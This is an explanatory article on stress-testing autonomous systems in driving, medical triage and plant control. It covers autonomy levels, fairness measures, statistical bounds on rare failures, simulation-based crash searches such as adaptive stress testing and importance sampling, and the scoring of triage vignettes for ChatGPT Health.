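# Stress-testing autonomous decision systems in transport, medicine and industry

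## What these systems decide, and what reviewers test

An autonomous decision system is software that chooses and carries out an action, or effectively determines it, without a person approving each decision. Examples include driverless cars, medical triage software and some industrial controllers, and a bad decision by any of them can injure someone. Stress testing means looking for the conditions under which such a system fails, rather than measuring its average performance. Developers, hospitals, academic researchers and government agencies run or review these tests before a system goes into use, and they keep looking for failures afterwards. When a system hurts someone, investigators use the records to establish what the software did and who should be held responsible.

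### One decision from each sector

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. The software has to recognise that the signal is dead, work out whose turn it is and choose when to move. Occasionally it also requests a confirmation check before the car proceeds. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and directed its fleet to pull over.

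Triage software decides how urgently a patient needs care. ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026, advises the public directly based on the symptoms they describe. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) had it choose one of four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor within weeks (B), see a doctor within 24–48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department (D). One of their vignettes (short written patient cases) described a 36-year-old with asthma who was still wheezing after using a rescue inhaler four times. The physicians' reference answer was D, but the software chose C in 28 of 32 responses. This error is called under-triage, a rating less urgent than the reference standard; over-triage is the opposite.

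The industrial example is a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. A program trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error towards a numerical reward) now adjusts them. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the software's co-developer, Yokogawa, describes a first run of 35 days in early 2022 with no manual takeover and no off-specification product. The program has since run for more than four years. These figures come from the companies involved.

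### How much the software decides alone

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) provides the standard vocabulary for driving. It defines six levels by the roles of the person and the software. At Level 0 the person does all the driving. Level 1 software controls either steering or speed. Level 2 software controls both, while the driver watches the road, supervises the software and takes over at once when necessary. From Level 3 upwards the software does all the driving within stated conditions and is called an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still need a person to take over. A Level 4 system performs its own fallback, the action taken to reach a safer state when it cannot continue, such as pulling over. A Level 5 system does the same, with no limits on roads, weather or region beyond those a competent human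 driver would face.

Level 2 and Level 4 cars can behave identically on a clear road, but they differ in who has to notice and deal with trouble. SAE International expects Level 2 software to miss some events, so the driver must keep watching. The occupant of a Level 4 car is a passenger and may be asleep. A test of a Level 2 car therefore has to cover the driver and the software together, including how well people supervise a system that usually works. At Level 4, the car's own fallback needs the hardest testing. A car's level depends on its design and the instructions to its user, so it cannot be determined just by watching the car. A driver who stops paying attention still has the driver's role.

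Waymo's cars qualify as Level 4 even though they send requests for help, because SAE International allows remote assistance at Levels 4 and 5. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the vehicle information or advice without driving it. But the San Francisco backlog suggests that the level number is a poor guide to how much a fleet depends on people in practice.

A level also means little without the operating conditions (the roads, weather, patients or plant states) for which a system is approved. In driving, these conditions are called the "operational design domain". SAE International's example is the airport shuttle, which has run at Level 4 for decades because it follows a fixed course behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather faces a much harder technical problem, despite the lower number. The conditions need exact wording because a system works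 as designed only when all of them hold at once. Industry practice seems to fall short of this. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, a summary of a week-long expert seminar, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024) reported that poorly specified and inconsistent operating conditions were a critical issue.

Medicine draws its main line between advice and autonomous decision. American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set that US doctors use to describe their services, sorts software into three categories, which an editorial panel revised in May 2026. Assistive software supplies relevant data without drawing conclusions. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, and leaves the interpretation to a clinician. Autonomous software interprets the data itself, at one of three levels:

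- **Level I:** the software recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician accepts or rejects it.
- **Level II:** the software is about to act, and the clinician gets a reasonable opportunity to cancel.
- **Level III:** the software starts the action, which continues unless a clinician intervenes.

US device law draws the same line, but based on whether the clinician can review the advice. Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency applies the exclusion. One criterion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that, in the agency's view, software for time-critical decisions may fail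 this criterion, but that the agency has not defined "time-critical". A commentary in the National Law Review adds that the degree of automation also matters. Advice that nobody has time to check is close to a decision. ChatGPT Health goes further, because no clinician stands between the answer and the patient. If a patient reads "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" and stays at home, the software has in effect made the decision.

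Plant engineers distinguish advisory control, in which a controller proposes settings for an operator to enter, from closed-loop control, in which the controller adjusts the equipment directly. ENEOS Materials began with advisory control. After training its control program on a simulator, the company had operators review each proposal for six months and type the accepted ones into the plant's control system. It then connected the program directly. Fixed limits still restricted the program's choices, and the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic trips that act when a reading passes a set point) stayed active.

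In all three sectors, what happens when the person does nothing is a fairly reliable guide to how much a system decides on its own. An advisory system leaves a valve where it was, while a closed-loop system moves it. A Level 2 car carries on towards whatever it failed to recognise, whereas a Level 4 car should stop itself.

### Fairness, controllability and accountability

Dangerous errors are the first thing any reviewer looks for. Beyond them, reviewers test three properties.

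Fairness has at least two meanings, and a system can satisfy one while failing the other. One meaning is equal treatment of like cases, so that two patients who differ only in race, for example, get the same answer. Reviewers can check this with a counterfactual test, changing only that attribute to see whether the decision changes. Ramaswamy and colleagues did this with their urgent and emergency cases and found under-triage in 19 of 112 responses for Black patients and 16 of 112 for white patients. The gap of 2.7 percentage points was not statistically significant, but the data were compatible with a gap anywhere from about −8 to +14 points, so they do not show that the software is fair either.

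Equal error rates across groups is a claim about populations. Take software that never sees a patient's race and under-triages asthma attacks 87.5% of the time and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, 15.6% of the time (the rates in the same study). Suppose that three quarters of one group's emergencies are asthma and one quarter ketoacidosis, and that the other group has the reverse. The under-triage rates are then

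$$0.75 \times 87.5\% + 0.25 \times 15.6\% \approx 70\%$$

$$0.25 \times 87.5\% + 0.75 \times 15.6\% \approx 34\%$$

The system treats similar cases the same way, but it still misses emergencies at twice the rate in one group as in another. The mix of illnesses in each group is invented for this example, but real populations also differ in their illnesses. Some fairness measures conflict, so no system can meet them all.

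Controllability is how far people can notice, correct or stop what a system is doing in time. (The car standard ISO 26262 also uses the word for a rating of whether a driver can avert harm.) A stop button provides only part of this control. ENEOS operators could switch the program off at any time, but a plant employee in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* recalled that operators phoned several times during the 35-day run to ask whether it was all right to switch it off. The program was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. In a fast-moving emergency, such a call could use up the time available to act.

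Accountability is the ability to establish what the system decided and why, and to identify who must explain the decision, repair the harm or pay for it. It depends on records as much as on law. Even with complete records, there is sometimes a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person seems to have had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed.

### How the failures arise

Six failure modes turn up in all three sectors. The entries in the table are illustrations, and not all of them have happened.

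| Failure mode | Driving | Triage | Plant control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situation | Signals fail across a whole district | An emergency builds slowly, without textbook signs | Feedstock arrives in a mix absent from training |
| Faulty or missing input | Dirt covers a camera | The patient leaves out a symptom | A level sensor sticks |
| Shift in population or environment | The service expands to a snowy city | A tool built on adults' records meets children | Equipment fouls with age |
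| Badly chosen objective | Training rewards smooth travel over early braking | Training rewards fewer hospital visits over catching emergencies | Training rewards steam savings over a stable level |
| Failed handover to a person | Remote staff answer too late | The clinician sees the alert after treatment starts | The operator hesitates to stop the program |
| Same fault across a fleet | Every car stalls at the same kind of junction | Every user with the same complaint gets the same bad advice | One controller design fails at several sites |

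Missing input affects accuracy more than tidy test cases suggest. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* describes research in which a language model gave accurate triage advice on its own but was far less accurate when real people supplied the information. Some people left out details or misread the model's first answer, and the model sometimes gave too much weight to a single term.

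Human drivers make different mistakes from one another, but machines with the same design and training are likely to fail identically and possibly at the same moment. Sparrow, Tate and colleagues warned of this in *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (2018), a study for the US Defense Department. Autonomous vehicles are usually programmed to stop when unsure, according to Fortune (2025), which is a sensible fallback for one car but causes a traffic jam when many do it together. Uniformity also helps with repairs. After the outage, Waymo began sending every car an update with information about regional power cuts.

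### Who the reviewers are, and what they can see

A developer's own safety team has the most access to the system, including source code, training data, simulators and complete logs. It can rerun a failure with one detail changed. However, it has a conflict of interest because it works for the company that wants to release the product.

A hospital committee choosing triage software typically gets the vendor's documents, and perhaps a trial on the hospital's own patient records, but seldom the code. Ethics boards review studies that involve human participants. They read the study plan and consent forms to judge the risk to those participants, a narrower task than evaluating the software.

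Outside researchers often have no more access than a customer. Ramaswamy and colleagues record in their supplement that five team members entered their cases through the public web page over three days in January 2026, with default settings and no choice of model version. They could vary the input and read the output but could not inspect the system itself, and a later update may have changed the behaviour they measured. For incidents on the road, outsiders rely heavily on what the company chooses to publish, and a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society argued after the outage that Waymo should be much more forthcoming.

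Regulators can demand documents and, where the law requires approval, refuse it. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises a United Nations proposal under which manufacturers of automated driving systems would run a safety management system; validate their systems through simulation, track tests and road tests; write a safety case; and report on performance after release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A companion regulation is not yet in force, and the notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object. Accident investigators become involved only after an event. The US National Transportation Safety Board can compel companies to hand over records, so it may see far more than any academic about the events it investigates.

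### Why average accuracy hides the failures

Overall accuracy is a weighted average,

$$A = \sum_k w_k a_k$$

where $w_k$ is the share of test cases in category $k$ and $a_k$ is the accuracy within it. In the ChatGPT Health test, the cases with a single correct answer came out like this:

| Correct level | Responses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% |
| B, doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% |
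| C, doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% |
| D, emergency department | 64 | 48.4% |
| All | 480 | 66.2% |

The 66.2% average doesn't show that the software under-triaged more than half of the emergencies. Realistic weights make the problem worse, because if 1% of users have an emergency, software that misses every one loses only one percentage point of accuracy. A needless appointment and a missed respiratory failure also count as equal errors in the average.

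Average accuracy can improve without a reduction in dangerous errors. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added laboratory results and vital signs to the cases, overall accuracy rose from 54.6% to 77.9%, but under-triage of emergencies showed no similar improvement. It went from 46.9% to 56.2%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Breaking the score down by urgency helps, though the result still depends on which cases the tester picked. The 64 emergency responses came from two illnesses, and the software under-triaged 52% of them. It made no under-triage errors in 128 responses on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and anaphylaxis. Pooling all six illnesses lowers the under-triage rate to 17%. Newer models do better overall but show a similar gap. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a test on respiratory questions,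 found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases and 8.0% of the high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% and 22.0%.

A score for the software alone may also be a poor measure of safety, which Troubitsyna and colleagues stress is a property of the whole system. At Yokkaichi, an interlock might make a wrong valve setting harmless. In San Francisco, each car could be right to wait for confirmation, yet the fleet could still block the street.

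More random testing does little to rule out rare failures. If $n$ independent trials produce no failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$. Ruling out a rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million failure-free trials. Those trials would have to match the distribution of conditions the system will meet in use, which Sparrow and colleagues argue nobody is likely to know for autonomous systems. They recommend searching efficiently for problem areas and recording enough of the software's internal workings to tell whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of action.

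## Searching for driving failures in simulation

Road miles alone cannot settle whether a driverless car is safe, because the $3/n$ bound on failure rates demands far too many of them. If every mile carries the same small chance $p$ of a fatal crash, a car drives $n$ miles without one with probability $(1-p)^n$. The bound is the value of $p$ that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

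In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles. Setting $3/n$ equal to that rate gives about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to drive that far.

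Safe cars would often fail this test too. A car exactly as safe as the average human driver has a 5% chance of finishing those miles without a death, and a car twice as safe has only about a 22% chance. The calculation also assumes that nothing changes during the test. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, note that software updates and changing surroundings can break this assumption. Crash rates from robotaxi fleets become useful evidence once the cars are in service, but they come too late to help a developer decide whether to release a new version.

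Simulated crashes hurt nobody, but most runs in random (Monte Carlo) simulation are uneventful, so testers guide the simulation towards failures.

### The most likely path to a crash

Adaptive stress testing is a search for the most probable way a system can fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, set out the method and used it on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of collisions. It works like this:

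1. The tester connects the driving software to a simulator of the road and defines the failure, for example any contact with a pedestrian. The search does not need the software's code.
2. The tester lists the disturbances, which are the random quantities that can affect the car, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's change of pace. A probability model, built from data or expert judgement, gives each disturbance $x$ a likelihood $p(x \mid s)$ when the simulation is in state $s$.
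3. A reinforcement-learning program, the adversary, takes over the disturbances. At each step it sees the state and picks a disturbance, the simulator moves to the next state, and the adversary receives a reward. This set-up is a Markov decision process, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and the choice made there.
4. Over many runs the adversary learns which choices earn the most reward in total. The tester keeps the best run that ended in a failure.

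The reward does most of the work:

$$R(s,x)=\begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure}\\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one}\\ \log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a non-negative constant, and $d$ is the miss distance, which measures how close the run came to a failure. The logarithms sum to the log-probability of the whole path, so among crashes, the most likely one has the highest total. The miss distance helps early on, before any run has crashed, because it lets the adversary distinguish near misses from wide ones.

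For a small invented example, take a pedestrian crossing in three steps. At each step the pedestrian stays on course with probability 0.8, speeds up slightly with probability 0.15 or breaks into a sprint with probability 0.001. (Other movements make up the rest.)

| Path | Three steps | Probability | Sum of logs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | On course, on course, sprint | 0.00064 | −7.35 | Crash |
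| B | Slightly faster each time | 0.0034 | −5.69 | Crash |
| C | On course each time | 0.512 | −0.67 | Misses by 2 m |

With $R_E = 0$, path B scores higher than path A because three mildly unusual steps are about five times as likely as one extreme sprint, so an engineer should look at B first. But if the penalty for path C is just its miss distance of 2, C scores −2.67, higher than both crashes, and the adversary would learn not to cause any. The penalty for missing has to be larger than the amount that log-probability subtracts from the score of any crash the tester cares about.

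Lee and colleagues search for the most likely failure because finding just any failure is too easy. For example, an oncoming driver can always swerve into the car's lane at the last moment. Their method also handles software whose internal state is hidden, as it was in their copy of ACAS X. The adversary then picks the seeds of the simulator's random-number generator, and reusing the same seeds reproduces the same run. Another version runs two systems side by side and rewards failures that occur in one but not the other, which helps a developer check whether an update has introduced new faults.

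### A pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to cars. The simulated car approached a crossing at 25 miles an hour, using a simple car-following formula adapted to stop for people in the road. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the noise in the car's measurements of position and speed. It lost 10,000 points for a run without a collision, plus 1,000 for each metre between car and pedestrian.

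They compared two search methods. Tree search records the choices it has tried as branches and spends more time on the promising ones. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network to choose the disturbances. The scores below measure how far the disturbances strayed from normal, and a score nearer zero means a more likely crash.

| Pedestrians (distance from the centre of the car's lane) | Tree search: simulator steps | Score | Deep learning: simulator steps | Score |
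|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 2 m away | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One, 4 m away | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two, 2 m and 5 m away | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found likelier crashes than tree search every time. Part of the gap came from tiny amounts of sensor noise that tree search never removed, but without that noise its scores would still have been worse (−71, −15 and −104). The paper's summary that deep learning needed "less than 1%" of the steps is correct for the first and third rows, but in the second row it needed 43%. The tree-search counts are the average for a single run multiplied by 100, to allow for the repeats needed for confidence in the result. A single run found the easy crash in about 18,500 steps.

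Only the second case exposed a fault in the car. The pedestrian walked almost normally, and the car hit them because it ignored anyone who had not yet stepped off the kerb. The fix is to make the car track people on the pavement as well. In the other two cases, Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian.

### How often failures happen

The probability of the most likely crash path covers only one exact sequence of events. Thousands of similar sequences may also end in a crash, so this probability alone is not enough to estimate how often the car will crash. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks.

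Importance sampling is the classic method for estimating a small probability. The tester draws disturbances from a distribution $q$ that makes failures common, then corrects for having done so:

$$\hat{P}_{\text{fail}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\text{run } i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose a car crashes whenever a certain sensor drops out, which happens on one drive in 10,000. A tester who simulates the dropout in half of 1,000 runs will see about 500 crashes. To correct for the inflated dropout rate, the tester counts each crash as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a crash. The total is then about 0.1 crashes in 1,000 runs, which matches the true rate of one in 10,000.

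However, the tester has to know roughly what causes the failures before choosing $q$. The ideal $q$ is the distribution of the failures themselves, which is unknown at the start. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) approximates it by working backwards from crashes to the states that led to them. This computation is manageable for two vehicles but quickly becomes too large for more, so the method splits a five-vehicle junction into pairs and learns how to combine the results.

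Adaptive splitting does not require choosing $q$. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, started with 250 random runs of a motorway lane change and measured how close each came to breaking a traffic rule. They set a cut-off that excluded the 25 safest runs and replaced those with copies of the remaining ones. Each copy kept the original's history until it first became more dangerous than the cut-off, then continued with fresh random noise. They repeated this with stricter cut-offs until the cut-off reached an actual violation. Each stage keeps 90% of the runs, so it multiplies the estimated probability of a violation by 0.9. After 50 stages, the estimate is $0.9^{50} \approx 0.5\%$.

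They checked the results against 100,000 ordinary random runs. The table gives estimated violations per 10,000 runs.

| Traffic rule | 100,000 random runs | 250 random runs | Importance sampling with a learned $q$ | Adaptive splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 91 | 120 | 0.07 | 88 |
| No unnecessary braking | 20 | 0 | Almost 0 | 15 |
| Do not obstruct traffic | 36 | 0 | Almost 0 | 47 |
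| Do not pass faster traffic on the left | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |

Importance sampling did badly because its learned distribution drifted towards a few very unlikely failures. Splitting did well on three of the rules but overestimated the probability of the rarest violation about sevenfold, and its estimates varied widely between repetitions. The reference value for that rule is also uncertain, since it rests on about five violations. The comparison somewhat favours splitting, because estimating a probability as low as 20 in 10,000 takes around 59 stages, or nearly 1,500 partial reruns on top of the original 250, and that many full random runs would probably have produced a few violations too. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that a fair comparison of effort is difficult.

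### Unavoidable crashes and repeated ones

A common complaint about these searches is that they fail cars for crashes nobody could have prevented, as happened in two of the three pedestrian cases. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found this problem in most methods that generate critical scenarios. Their remedy is to work out beforehand whether a safe response exists. Take a car at distance $x_e$ from a merge point, travelling at speed $v_e$. Another vehicle approaches the same point from distance $x_a$ at the speed limit $v_l$, and a third stands still at distance $x_f$ beyond it. The car can safely wait if its braking distance $B(v_e)$ is no more than $x_e$. It can safely go first if

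$$T(x_e, v_e) \le \frac{x_a}{v_l} \quad\text{and}\quad B(v_m) \le x_f$$

where $T$ is the time it needs to reach the merge point under acceleration and $v_m$ is its speed on arrival. If the car needs 3 seconds and the other vehicle is doing 15 metres a second, the gap must be at least 45 metres. At 40 metres the car should wait. If it also has no room to brake, the test is invalid.

Another complaint is that a search may keep finding the same kind of crash. The best recent evidence on both points comes from Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. The truck-automation company Torc Robotics supported the work, and its staff co-wrote the paper. Earlier demonstrations had mostly used simple academic driving models, which crash far more readily. In the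 simulation, a vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The noise grew with distance, to a typical error of 2 metres along the road at a range of 50 metres. Warner and colleagues meant the noise to represent the worst error that a sensor meeting its specification would produce.

One study compared adaptive stress testing with diffusion-based failure sampling. The diffusion-based method starts with random noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, trains a generative model to produce similar sequences, and repeats the process.

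| Method | Test runs | Runs that crashed | Average log-probability | Computing cost per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | About 3% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both methods picked the noise to cause crashes, so neither percentage is a crash rate for the truck. Both had also trained on 1,000 earlier runs. By the $3/n$ bound, the random runs show only that the crash rate under this noise is below 0.15%, which is compatible with the crashes that the searches found.

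Adaptive stress testing needed much less computation per crash than diffusion-based sampling, but its crashes all followed a similar pattern, a problem known as mode collapse. Its crashes were also less likely than those from diffusion-based sampling, so it had failed to find the most likely crash, which was the aim of its search. The adversary had even added unnecessary rightward noise before a crash that required a leftward error.

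Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine crashes from diffusion-based sampling as unavoidable because stopping in time would have required harder braking than the truck can manage. They attributed the other five to the planner. This rule probably undercounts the planner's failures, because a truck that reacts late also ends up needing to brake harder than it can. On average, the required braking exceeded the truck's limit only 0.23 seconds before impact.

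Testers can group crashes to find out how many distinct failures they have. Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis, a way of summarising many sequences by the few patterns that account for most of their variation, and grouped the stress-testing crashes into three clusters. Replaying the typical noise of each cluster caused crashes again in every scenario they tried. *Dynasto* (2026) instead records each failure as a sequence of events, such as the other car braking in the same lane, then removes duplicates and groups the rest. Neither technique can reveal a kind of failure that the search never reached.

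### Simulators and roads

Warner and colleagues did not check whether their simulated crashes would happen to a real truck, and most work in this area omits the same check. Without it, engineers can waste time on crashes that could never happen and miss real hazards that the simulator leaves out, which may kill someone.

Zhao and colleagues propose a statistical check. A tester estimates the failure rate from real driving and from simulation, and accepts the simulator if the two estimates differ by less than a chosen tolerance with a chosen confidence. In their invented example, the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%:

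- The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The confidence comes out at 83%, so the simulator fails.
- Doubling the simulated runs yields 102 near misses in 4,000 (2.55%) and raises the confidence to 91%, which is still too low.
- The tester improves the simulator itself and gets 58 near misses in 2,000 runs (2.9%). The confidence now just exceeds 95%.

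Running more simulations reduces random error but doesn't correct inaccuracies in the simulator. In the example, scaling up to 50,000 runs gives a near-miss rate between 2.69% and 2.98%. That range applies only to the simulator, and the check allowed the rate on the road to differ from the simulated rate by up to 2 percentage points, several times the width of the range.

The method also works poorly for rare events. Five hundred road scenarios are enough to count near misses, but they will usually contain no crashes, and an inaccurate simulator that also produces none would pass. Even when the failure rates match, the failures themselves can differ between the simulator and the road. Zhao and colleagues therefore want separate evidence that the simulator's physics is right, and they would repeat the check as road data accumulate.

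Combining real and simulated testing narrows the gap between them somewhat. *VP-AutoTest* (2025) describes a platform that exposes a test vehicle to virtual traffic and makes that traffic more aggressive when the vehicle copes well. The tests use the vehicle's real brakes and steering, but a model still generates the other drivers' behaviour.

### Knowing when to stop

Test suites often use coverage as a stopping rule, meaning the share of scenario types or parameter combinations already tried. Zhao and colleagues object that dividing continuous quantities such as speed into boxes is arbitrary, and that even 100% coverage does not translate into a probability of crashing. They suggest measuring the probability of failure per scenario:

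$$\theta = \sum_i \theta_i \, w_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the share of real driving in scenario type $i$, and $\theta_i$ is the probability of failure within that type. Testing can stop when the estimate of $\theta$, including its uncertainty, falls below an agreed limit.

To see how the weights affect the overall failure rate, suppose a car fails once per million scenarios of ordinary traffic (90% of driving), ten times per million cut-ins (9%) and 1,000 times per million dark traffic signals (1%). The total is 11.8 failures per million scenarios, and dark signals account for 85% of them. If a power cut raises dark signals to 30% of driving, the total rises to about 300 per million with no change in the software. These figures are made up, but San Francisco's outage caused this kind of shift in driving conditions.

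It may seem obvious that targeted scenarios improve safety faster than random miles. Zhao and colleagues show that this depends on where the fault lies. They assume a single fault, which causes a failure in a fraction $q$ of random scenarios and disappears once a test reveals it. After $t$ random tests the expected failure probability is

$$q(1-q)^t$$

With scenario-based testing, which runs $t_i$ tests of each type $i$ with a chance $d_i$ per test of revealing the fault, it is

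$$q\prod_i (1-d_i)^{t_i}$$

Suppose 10,000 tests are available for 100 scenario types, and one type has a fault that shows up in 1% of its scenarios. Scenario-based testing gives each type 100 tests, so it misses the fault with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$. Random testing draws scenarios as often as they occur in real driving. It misses the fault 90% of the time if the type makes up 0.1% of driving, but only about once in 22,000 sets of 10,000 tests if the type makes up 10%. The two methods are equally likely to miss the fault when the type makes up 1% of driving, because it then gets the same share of the tests under both.

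The number of faults found is also a poor guide to safety. Zhao and colleagues cite an old IBM study in which more than 60% of software faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these may improve safety less than fixing one fault that often causes failures. Random miles, though, include many easy passes. Li and colleagues give the example of two cars approaching a merge at equal speed, with a danger zone of 5 metres on either side. If their distances from the merge differ by more than 10 metres, they cannot collide even when neither driver pays attention.

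Companies don't seem to have solved this either. For *From Research to Practice* (2026), Song, Nouri and colleagues worked with 21 practitioners at a large carmaker. A small panel of them rated 12 open problems, and two tied for first: how to test end-to-end driving software, and how to argue that such testing is complete. The researchers screened 1,389 papers and kept 17, of which 16 cover generating critical scenarios and one covers completeness. Nobody could say what coverage to aim for or how it relates to safety.

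### Driving software that learns everything end to end

Conventional driving software has separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movement and planning a route. End-to-end software uses a neural network to turn sensor data into driving decisions, so testers have fewer intermediate steps to examine. Li and colleagues tested four modular autopilots and four end-to-end ones in simulation. All eight were openly available research or development systems rather than those of a robotaxi service.

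Li and colleagues checked an assumption behind most stress testing, that a car which passes a hard test will also pass easier versions. This was false for all four end-to-end systems. In some kinds of manoeuvre, they passed a difficult case but had an accident or broke a safety rule in an easier one, in 1.7% to 7.3% of tests. Among the modular systems, only Apollo did this, in 3.9% of lane-change tests. Errors close to the limit were much more common in both groups. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the eight systems misjudged the switch from waiting to going in 47.5% to 71.5% of tests. The researchers chose those tests to be near the limit, so the figures don't predict crash rates on ordinary roads.

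Irrelevant details also changed some decisions. An end-to-end system called LMDrive merged safely ahead of a car 35 metres from the merge point, but waited when the tester added a second car behind that one, at 45 metres. Testers also couldn't assume that a safe manoeuvre would stay safe if the car began it halfway through. When Apollo began braking at 27.5 metres a second, it needed 26 metres more to stop than it had needed after slowing to that speed from 30. Seven of the eight autopilots showed this weakness when braking, and it isn't confined to end-to-end systems, since Apollo is modular. Results like these undermine any plan to test only the hardest cases and infer that the car will handle easier ones safely.

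The practitioners who worked with Song and colleagues found most of the 16 scenario generators promising but doubted that many of the scenarios were realistic. They were unsure whether changes to individual pixels matched anything a camera would record. They were more interested in a method that puts misleading patterns on a pedestrian's clothing, because they had seen clothing colours hide people from the software (a weakness that could affect some groups more than others). They gave low priority to a method that finds deadlocks between several automated vehicles, because deadlocks are less dangerous than collisions, but that ranking looks questionable for operators of large fleets after what happened in San Francisco.

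Newer generators are designed to keep the traffic believable. *Evaluation as Evolution* (2026) searches directly over the paths of the surrounding vehicles and penalises paths that differ from normal traffic, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. *SPHINX* (2026) starts with evidence of how a particular driving system fails and generates scenarios aimed at the same weakness. Developers can also retrain the system on such scenarios, which may well make it safer. But a scenario used for training no longer provides independent evidence of safety, so developers need to reserve other scenarios for the final test.

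## Testing medical triage with written cases

Testers of driverless cars can simulate the road, but nobody has a comparable simulator of a sick person describing symptoms, so testers of triage software use written cases. They vary some of the details and compare each of the software's answers with an urgency level that clinicians chose beforehand. This is quick and puts no patient at risk, but the result can depend heavily on which illnesses the testers pick and what form of answer they require. Both choices became points of dispute after Ramaswamy and colleagues published their test of ChatGPT Health in February 2026.

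### Building and scoring the cases

Their test worked like this:

1. They wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. This made 60 vignettes.
2. One team member collected the relevant medical guidelines. Three physicians then set the reference level for each vignette independently. Half the vignettes got a single correct level (clear cases) and half got two adjacent levels, either of which was acceptable (borderline cases).
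3. They varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's sex, a remark about how serious the problem was, and an obstacle to care such as lack of transport. Two settings for each gave $2^4 = 16$ conditions, and therefore 960 prompts.
4. They sent each prompt once, in a new conversation. It told the software to use only the information in the message and to choose one letter from A to D, even if it would normally ask questions first.

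To score the answers, a tester can number the levels from 1 (A) to 4 (D) and compute

$$e = \text{level chosen} - \text{reference level}$$

A negative $e$ is under-triage and a positive $e$ is over-triage. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses both $e$ and its absolute value, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. A chatbot that rates an emergency C and a sore throat B has an average $e$ of zero despite getting both wrong. For safety, the more useful figure is the emergency under-triage rate:

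$$U_D = \frac{\text{emergencies rated A, B or C}}{\text{all emergencies}}$$

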